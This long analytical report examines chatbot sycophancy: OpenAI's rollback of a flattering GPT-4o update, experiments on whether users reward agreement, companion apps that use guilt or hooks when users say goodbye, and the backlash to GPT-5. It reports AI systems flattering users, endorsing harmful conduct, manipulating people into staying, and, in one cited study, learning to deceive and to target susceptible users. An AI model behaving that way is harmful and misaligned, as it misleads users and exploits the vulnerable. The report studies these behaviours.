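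OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided to withdraw HH, and Altman wrote on X that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, staff changed the system prompt. On Monday they began the rollback, which took about 24 hours, and the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room to find the cause. On Tuesday, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day.

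OpenAI made its first mitigation about two days after the rollout finished and had restored the old version for everyone about two days after that. Microsoft had needed ten days to limit Bing's conversations. OpenAI had a large advantage because it could restore the version people had been using the week before. Microsoft had no earlier Bing chatbot to restore, apart from the one it had tested in India.

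OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's instruction to match the user's "vibe" did not cause the flattery. The instruction had seemed the obvious cause when Willison (2025) published the old and new wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model at OpenAI, had added to that impression by saying that the launch prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found an antidote. Willison later added a correction citing OpenAI's confirmation, and other observers said that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt, which told the model to be direct and avoid flattery, was a temporary workaround until the rollback was complete.

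Outside experts doubted that a prompt could do more than that. Mikhail Parakhin, who had since left Microsoft, argued that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the behavior is part of the model and no instruction can switch it off (The Decoder, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that an instruction against sycophancy might only teach the model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious".

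### Why did test users like what other users mocked?

OpenAI has not published the results of the A/B test, so nobody outside the company knows how large HH's lead was, how long the test ran or how many people took part beyond "a small number". Outsiders have to judge the explanations by how well they fit what happened afterward.

Short exposure is the explanation OpenAI came closest to giving. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the same point by comparing the model to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the old one in taste tests and then failed as a product. She suggested that a flattering answer probably wins side by side, but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere.

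This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the timing well. The complaints started almost at once, so many of the people making them had used HH for a day or two at most. Test users had also come back to it more often, when one would expect them to come back less if its appeal had faded. The explanation works better if users had been growing irritated since March, when OpenAI released the previous update, which also flattered them.

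Another possibility is that the users who complained differed from those in the A/B test. The test averaged over a small share of ChatGPT's users, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who objected as OpenAI's most vocal users. OpenAI put its audience at 500 million people a week, so even if only one in 10,000 had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints. A large majority could have been content with HH throughout the weekend. Jang said that some users appreciated the outgoing, emoji-heavy personality, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it cringeworthy.

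The thumbs data may have had a similar bias. Lambert says he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People understandably click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but those who click thumbs-up may be a small and unusual group. If so, OpenAI trained the model partly on the tastes of easily pleased users.

The mockery often took the form of one person posting an answer for others to laugh at. This seems to fit better with a difference between private ratings and public judgment than with a difference in audience, which explains the volume of the complaints but not their form. A test user privately rates an answer about their own plan, and if ChatGPT calls the plan brilliant, they may well think it has understood them. When the same person sees a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a stranger's plan to sell excrement on a stick, they have no stake in the plan and can see at once that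 the praise is worthless.

Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought sycophancy probably results from training in which the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Schulman called the choice of whether to use the same person or someone else as the judge important and understudied. In a consumer app's A/B test, the person who writes the prompt is nearly always the judge. A company could fairly easily ask other people to rate a sample of the conversations, and might then learn before the launch roughly what OpenAI learned over that weekend.

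Many of the famous examples also came from prompts designed to expose bad answers, including the soggy cereal cafe and a case VentureBeat describes in which a user pretended to have paranoid delusions. People who write such prompts already know what a good answer looks like and are eager to post a bad one, whereas users in an A/B test mostly ask real questions.

All three explanations are probably partly right. The difference between private and public judgment seems the most important for understanding what gets corrected, because it suggests that flattery can keep pleasing the person who receives it while looking absurd to everyone else. If so, the screenshots let other people see a problem that more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not have revealed.

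OpenAI was also lucky that HH's flattery was clumsy. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, said people were talking about sycophancy that week only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered users more subtly might have won the same A/B test without producing any replies striking enough to share as screenshots.

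### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI reverted to GG, the version from late March. Its April 29 announcement described GG as having "more balanced behavior", which was true compared with HH. But in his apology, Altman had called the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates too sycophantic. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) dates that post to April 27, the day OpenAI decided to revert. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG, so by Altman's own account the replacement also flattered users too much.

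In its March 27 release notes, OpenAI described GPT-4o as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, and reported that early testers thought it better understood what they meant. But eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes in which people complained that ChatGPT was relentlessly chipper and did not challenge even their worst ideas.

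OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and the company did not want to lose those gains. The release notes date the previous update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT to January 29, so going back to that version, which OpenAI had described as "a bit more enthusiastic" in its use of emoji, would have lost two months of improvements. A rollback restores everything about an earlier version, including its faults, and a company that changes personality and ability in the same update can't undo the personality changes without also undoing the changes in ability.

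If the fault began with HH, OpenAI responded within days, but if it began with GG on March 27, the company took a month to act, and the rollback then left a milder form of the fault in place for hundreds of millions of people. Public anger had been aimed at HH and largely subsided once HH was gone, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that ChatGPT continued to act as a yes-man for some users, including some in crisis, throughout the spring and summer.

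### What OpenAI promised

The April 29 post was mostly about the product, and the May 2 post mostly about how OpenAI decides what to release. Between them, the company said that it would:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and test more broadly whether models follow the Model Spec;
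- give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, and improve its A/B tests;
- let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase and comment on them before release;
- announce even subtle updates, and include their known limitations;
- change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction;
- offer several default personalities and other ways for users to adjust the chatbot, and explore ways for the wider public to influence its default behavior.

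OpenAI also said it would treat personal advice as a more meaningful part of its safety work. People were using ChatGPT for deeply personal matters much more than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI admitted that such use had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses the April mistake most directly. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped HH from launching. But the rule is internal and depends on judgment, so the next team with a popular candidate and a few unhappy experts would face much the same argument.

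The promise about long-term satisfaction may not prevent the same mistake, because a company that measured satisfaction by return visits might choose HH again. Test users were more likely to come back each day to HH than to the other versions. The promise would help if flattery pleased people at first and annoyed them later. Otherwise, the company would need to measure something closer to whether people were better off for having asked, which is much harder to determine from usage data.

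Letting users choose ChatGPT's personality would not remove the flattery either. Jang hoped that every user could eventually shape ChatGPT to suit them, including by asking it to criticize their ideas. This would help people who know they want candor, but those who prefer admiration could presumably ask for that too.

At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI's promise to communicate is easier to check because its release notes are public, and it made a good start. In May 2025, it announced a small change to the instructions that tell GPT-4o when to generate an image. On June 6, it disclosed that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, another model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The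 next day, it listed the known limitations of a voice upgrade, including occasional sounds resembling advertisements. Some later entries are less detailed. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Instant would be "more measured and grounded in tone" but listed no limitations.

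## Do people reward chatbots for flattery and emotional pressure?

People reward chatbots for flattery, up to a point. In experiments, they rate a chatbot that takes their side higher than one that criticizes them, and say they are more willing to use it again. But making an already agreeable chatbot more flattering seems to bring no further reward. Emotional pressure, such as pleading with a user who wants to leave, keeps people in the conversation longer but doesn't make them enjoy it more.

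A user can like an answer without returning to the product, and can return without benefiting. OpenAI's A/B test of the withdrawn GPT-4o update measured whether users liked answers and came back, but not whether they benefited. Academic experiments usually measure liking well, but ask people whether they would come back instead of tracking whether they do.

### Agreement compared with disapproval

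In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots approve of what people do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted against the writer. On average, the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51 percent of the time.

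In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's conduct in 39 percent of cases. The models' rate was 48 percent higher, according to the article, which doesn't make clear whether this means 48 percentage points (a rate of 87 percent) or 48 percent of 39 (a rate of about 58 percent). The models also endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to some work.

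The 47 percent figure sounds worse than it is because it leaves out replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved. For a typical model, only 1,432 of 6,560 replies counted. If the rest had counted as non-endorsements, the rate would have been about 10 percent. The Reddit result is more reliable, although it depends on accepting a forum's votes as the standard. The researchers checked it against the judgments of paid online workers and got similar results.

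Three experiments then tested how approval affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being the person the Reddit voters had judged wrong in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

The approving chatbot made people surer that they were right. In the live conversations, they rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25 percent. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship fell by half a point, or 10 percent. The effects were larger for the imaginary disputes, where willingness to make amends fell by 21 percent in one experiment and 28 percent in the other. Presumably people have firmer views about a quarrel they have lived through than about one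 they have only read about.

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving ones.

People nevertheless preferred the approving chatbot. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9 percent more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. Whether the replies were written in a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company that removed the emoji and exclamation marks but left the agreement in place would therefore probably not fix much.

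The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. It isn't very surprising that people would rather hear they were right than wrong. The approving chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, but hardly any company sells a chatbot designed to disapprove. The results therefore don't show what a company would gain or lose by making today's chatbots slightly more or less flattering.

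### Is more flattery better?

Later experiments compared flattery with a chatbot's ordinary behavior and had less alarming results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people each make 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with another person or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

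The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Adding more flattery slightly reduced its appeal. On five-point scales, people found the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task (about 65 percent did overall), though the evidence for that drop is weak. The researchers acted on this choice for some participants, which makes it somewhat better evidence than a hypothetical question about returning.

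These effects are tiny, but if people preferred ever more flattery, they should have gone in the opposite direction. The choice of model had a larger effect. Usefulness ratings were 0.18 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o, and the share of participants who wanted the same chatbot again was more than 5 percentage points higher.

The ordinary chatbot also seems to have helped people. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). It also moved the choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected it to push people further apart. The more flattering version had no clear effect either way, so the extra flattery appears to have canceled most of the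 benefit.

(These were mostly impersonal decisions. Few people's self-respect depends on a stock forecast, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where someone's identity or ego is involved.)

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found no reward for extra flattery, but it did find a penalty for candor. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to flatter, one mildly and one strongly.

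In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the strongly flattering one. Yet participants rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one, with averages of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26. Neither flattering version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one.

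Participants never saw those test results and didn't know that one version was more reliable. They were also discussing opinions, which may have no right answer for a chatbot to defend. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its readiness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accurate version expressed itself. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate these explanations with their data. If people mainly disliked the manner, a company could make a chatbot that is both candid and popular, but if they disliked the disagreement itself, the company would have to accept lower ratings to keep its chatbot candid.

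Their second experiment suggests that candor might at least be harmless in practical work. Another 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. The accurate version led them to add about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the ordinary version, but the finished emails were no better or worse. Flattery did not keep people talking longer, since they had about the same number of exchanges with every version in both the email task and the policy discussions.

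People seem to prefer agreement more strongly when they discuss personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a situation in their own lives with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

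These findings would be consistent if people's liking for agreement rises until roughly the level current chatbots provide, then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users give them little reason to increase it. Both could be right, in which case companies would have a commercial reason to keep flattery near its current level.

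The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a possible exception, since it flattered more than its predecessor and still did well with test users. But it also differed in other ways, and people bring ChatGPT personal matters, which are much closer to the conversations in Ibrahim and colleagues' study than to a stock forecast.

### Would people choose candor if they noticed the flattery?

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expected of AI. People may still reward flattery because they don't recognize it when it is aimed at them.

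*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of political attitudes, found that people regarded flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Brief conversations with the flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and made people more inclined to think themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

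Rathje and colleagues also found that validation made the conversations enjoyable, while a one-sided selection of facts made users' views more extreme and more certain. A company that removed only the validation might therefore make its chatbot less enjoyable but still mislead users. These results apply to chatbots the researchers deliberately made flattering or disagreeable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, the same work covered four polarized political issues and found that standard models had no effect on attitudes.

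*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) showed that a chatbot can mislead people in this way without complimenting them. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule in a classic puzzle. An ordinary chatbot supplied evidence that fitted their guesses, much like one instructed to do so, and their confidence in those guesses rose by an average of 5.4 points. Random examples would have included some that fitted the true rule but not the guess, and without those counterexamples people would find it hard to notice the mistake and complain.

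Open praise is easier to notice than simple agreement, and it may make users trust a chatbot somewhat less. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement without flattery increased trust. If that result holds more widely, a backlash against gushing praise would teach companies to make their chatbots agree more discreetly.

None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would be to tell people that a chatbot tends to flatter them and then let them choose. Ibrahim and colleagues list this as a question for future work. The closest result is discouraging. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, people trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. However, a minority seems to want candor for its own sake. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice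 experiment, people who picked the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### When the user says goodbye

Unlike flattery, emotional pressure can increase engagement without giving people something they like. The best evidence for this comes from *companion chatbots*, which companies sell mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so the companies benefit when people stay longer.

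In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or acting as if they needed permission to go.

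| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers' headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended these replies. The companies might have written them into instructions, trained the model in a way that produced them, or never noticed them. Character.ai, for example, offers millions of user-created characters.

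In three collections of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent included a farewell from the user. The rate rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so the most engaged users are the most exposed to pressure when they say goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. After the plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. The most effective manipulative message was a hook, in which the companion said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before they left. It kept people for an average of 98 seconds, and they sent 3.6 more messages. The other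 tactics, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for an average of 42 to 63 seconds.

The researchers describe the increase as up to 14 times, which must refer to the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold. Part of the effect is built into the comparison, because a plain farewell ends a conversation, while a promise to say one more thing invites at least one reply. The participants were paid, had first used the companion that day, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The experiment shows that the tactics can delay an exit by a minute or so, but it can't show that they bring people back the next day.

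Its most useful finding is that curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some were angry, but 43 percent responded politely, and a few reassured the chatbot. A company that tracked only messages and minutes would count these attempts to leave as an improvement.

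In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook had a similar effect whether they had talked with the companion for 5 minutes or 15. They rated their enjoyment at about 57 out of 100 with or without the hook. The hook's effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on any attachment to the companion.

Whether people resented the pressure depended on the tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and asked, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 for a neutral farewell, 70 for the pleading message and 74 for the message in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm. Those two messages also made people much more willing to warn others about the app. The hook scored 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell, and did not make people more willing to warn others.

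The tactic that kept people longest therefore provoked no measurable backlash. A company responding to complaints could remove the arm-grabbing messages and keep the ones that arouse curiosity. Some participants in the earlier experiment did complain on Reddit, unprompted, and called the companion "clingy" and "possessive". They were reacting to obvious neediness, and people may not object in the same way when a chatbot exploits their curiosity.

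The evidence on resentment is weaker than the evidence on staying. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow real users to see who quit. People who read one message from a fictional app may misjudge how they would feel after months with a companion they are fond of, and could turn out to be more forgiving or much angrier.

### Training on people's reactions

These preferences have more influence when a company uses them in post-training. According to Naveed and Fain, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human preference data can favor answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful.

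In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get better feedback. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

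Ordinary testing could easily miss a chatbot that manipulates susceptible users. If 2 percent of users are susceptible and a company asks 50 randomly chosen people to try a new version, there is about a 36 percent chance that none of them is susceptible. A susceptible tester would probably give the chatbot a good rating. Either way, the version would look fine on average, and it might even look slightly better than an honest one.

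However, Williams and Carroll built the susceptible users into their simulation, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does. Training on real feedback has had milder results, such as the repeated goodbyes at Meta and the general flattery at OpenAI, which is somewhat reassuring. Neither company reported that its model had singled out susceptible people, but targeted manipulation would be hard to find, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

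### Are people better off?

Three longer experiments help show whether flattery becomes less appealing over time and whether people who keep returning to a chatbot benefit, which single conversations can't show. None of the three fully measures how much people like the chatbot, whether they return and whether they are better off, all in the same study.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the study that deals most directly with flattery. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 sessions with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot or were assigned no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy approval might do some harm.

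People liked the affirming chatbot throughout the three weeks. They found it more helpful than the others, felt better after talking to it and felt more understood. The feeling of being understood grew over time, although the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. This is evidence against the idea that flattery pleases people for a few days and then annoys them, at least in private conversations about personal problems.

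It is harder to say whether they would have returned on their own, because the researchers paid a bonus for completing every session. Dropout did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but the bonus could easily have hidden a difference. As a substitute measure, the researchers asked each week whether people would rather turn to the chatbot or to friends and family for advice. People still preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the affirming chatbot than among users of the neutral one.

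Users of the affirming chatbot were not detectably better off, and in one respect they were slightly worse off. They rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. The researchers' explanation is that the affirming chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends did, which made time with friends less satisfying by comparison. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated. Users of the affirming chatbot did not spend less time with other people, and emotional well-being did not differ between the groups.

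Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap between pleasure and benefit in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model internally to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, which is related to flattery but distinct from it. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points, but the effect shrank as the sessions went on. After a month, it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

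The joint study by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), is the closest to ordinary use, because people could decide how much to talk. Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, and measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The study relates to flattery only indirectly, but its data can be used to compare how much people chose to use a chatbot with how they were doing.

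The assigned experimental conditions had no significant effect, according to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). But people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, some of the heaviest users may look like the most satisfied customers while doing worse than other users.

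## What happens when users protest against a safer or less flattering chatbot?

In the two best-documented cases, the company gave the old behavior back to some users and kept the change for the rest. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model on August 7, 2025, restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within a week, and retired it from ChatGPT six months later. Luka removed erotic roleplay from its companion app Replika in February 2023 and restored it the next month, but only for people who had already been using the app.

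### The week GPT-4o came back

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, it also removed GPT-4o and several other older models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 pushed back against delusional thinking and did better than GPT-4o in outside tests. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab found that it handled simulated crises much better but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot. GPT-5 was therefore probably safer for most people, but the gains are less certain for people who talked to it for hours every day.

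OpenAI's launch demonstration included a eulogy for GPT-4o, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), so the company does not seem to have expected many users to mourn the model.

Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. When Altman took questions on Reddit about the launch, many people asked for the old model, and some said they had canceled their subscriptions.

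Accounts of how quickly OpenAI reversed itself differ, probably because it did so in stages. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says 24 hours, which fits Altman's early promise on Reddit. *'We Hear You'* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Altman also admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits. Platformer dates the promised return to Sunday, August 10. By Monday, subscribers could find GPT-4o through a setting for older models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that on Tuesday Altman announced it was back in the menu by default for all paying users, and said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

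Free users did not get GPT-4o back, so the most vulnerable among them stayed on the safer model, while equally vulnerable subscribers could return to GPT-4o.

### Cold replies, broken routines and a faulty switch

People objected to at least four different things, and OpenAI could fix three of them without making ChatGPT any less safe.

The most conspicuous complaint was about tone. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes posts from users who described GPT-5 as an "overworked secretary" and from one who wrote of losing "my only friend overnight". About a week after the launch, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to restore some of GPT-4o's warmth, according to an interview that OODA Loop reproduced.

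Other users had lost a work tool. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a creative professional who called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business". Such users had learned the model's quirks and built routines around them. A few months' notice would have given them time to adapt and met much of their complaint, but it would only have postponed the loss for someone who thought of GPT-4o as a friend.

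Heavy users also objected to GPT-5's usage limits. Subscribers could initially send 200 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, according to The Decoder. OpenAI raised the limit to 3,000.

Finally, many people thought GPT-5 gave worse answers, and for part of the launch they were right. An automatic switch, or router, was supposed to send each question to the appropriate version of GPT-5, but Altman said it had failed for a time, which made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI repaired the router, adjusted how it chose between versions, and promised to show users which one had answered. But some complaints about quality probably had other causes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a post in which a fiction writer described GPT-5 pretending to have read a story.

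Lai's study gives a rough idea of how often people raised each kind of complaint. She and a colleague coded 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or similar tasks. Since 6.3 percent did both, posts expressing only attachment outnumbered those describing only practical reliance by roughly three to one.

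These proportions don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the hashtag was for people who wanted one particular model back, so someone annoyed by usage limits had little reason to use it. More than half the posts also fitted none of the study's ten categories.

Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights. Many posts support this, including one from a user who wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". The statistical evidence is weaker. Lai compared posts that described losing a choice with posts that used the language of rights, but she counted talk of choice and consent as language about rights. The two groups of posts would therefore probably have overlapped even if the lost choice had not caused the protest.

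### Complaint before cancellation

OpenAI probably reversed itself because users complained, not because it had already lost many customers. A day is too short to learn much from cancellations. According to Futurism, Altman told reporters that API traffic had doubled in 48 hours and that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. Launch publicity might explain those highs, and OpenAI could have been losing subscribers despite them. Still, nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that users were leaving in large numbers.

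In Hirschman's terms, voice (complaining) worked before exit (leaving) could. The threat of exit may have helped, because the complainers were often paying customers. Altman made the decision himself. At a dinner with reporters a week after the launch, he said OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

He also seemed surprised by how attached people were, although OpenAI had encountered the problem before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Replika used OpenAI's technology in 2020, when distraught users said they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI's staff debated whether to allow this use. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it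 was foreseen".

### Code Orange

OpenAI returned GPT-4o to subscribers with restrictions. On September 2, 2025, it announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Late that month, after users noticed the substitutions, Nick Turley confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI could therefore offer GPT-4o while withholding it in some of the conversations where it was most likely to do harm. The protesters objected to this too, and petitioned OpenAI to stop answering with a model they had not selected.

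In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

OpenAI could have reached the goal without making ChatGPT more flattering, for example with faster answers or better search. But it already knew from the update it withdrew in April that flattery might help. Turley also complained specifically about how the safer model connected with people, which suggests that he saw its manner as part of the problem.

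In the middle of the same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". He also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which would end the prohibition that dated from the dispute over Replika. In August, he had criticized companies that built "Japanese anime sex bots" and said that OpenAI would not do that. The plan was a noticeable change of direction in two months, although allowing erotic text is different from selling an anime companion. In January 2026, OpenAI was still working on its version for adults.

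Whether OpenAI was undoing its own safety improvement depends largely on what the "friendly" setting changed. Cheng and colleagues found that approval, not a warm style, made people surer that they were right. If a friendly ChatGPT disagrees with users as often as a candid one, OpenAI may have given people the warmth they missed without much of the harm. If it agrees more often, OpenAI has restored part of the original fault. In its statements about these options, OpenAI describes how ChatGPT feels to use, but not whether a warmer setting changes how often it disagrees.

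### One user in a thousand

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

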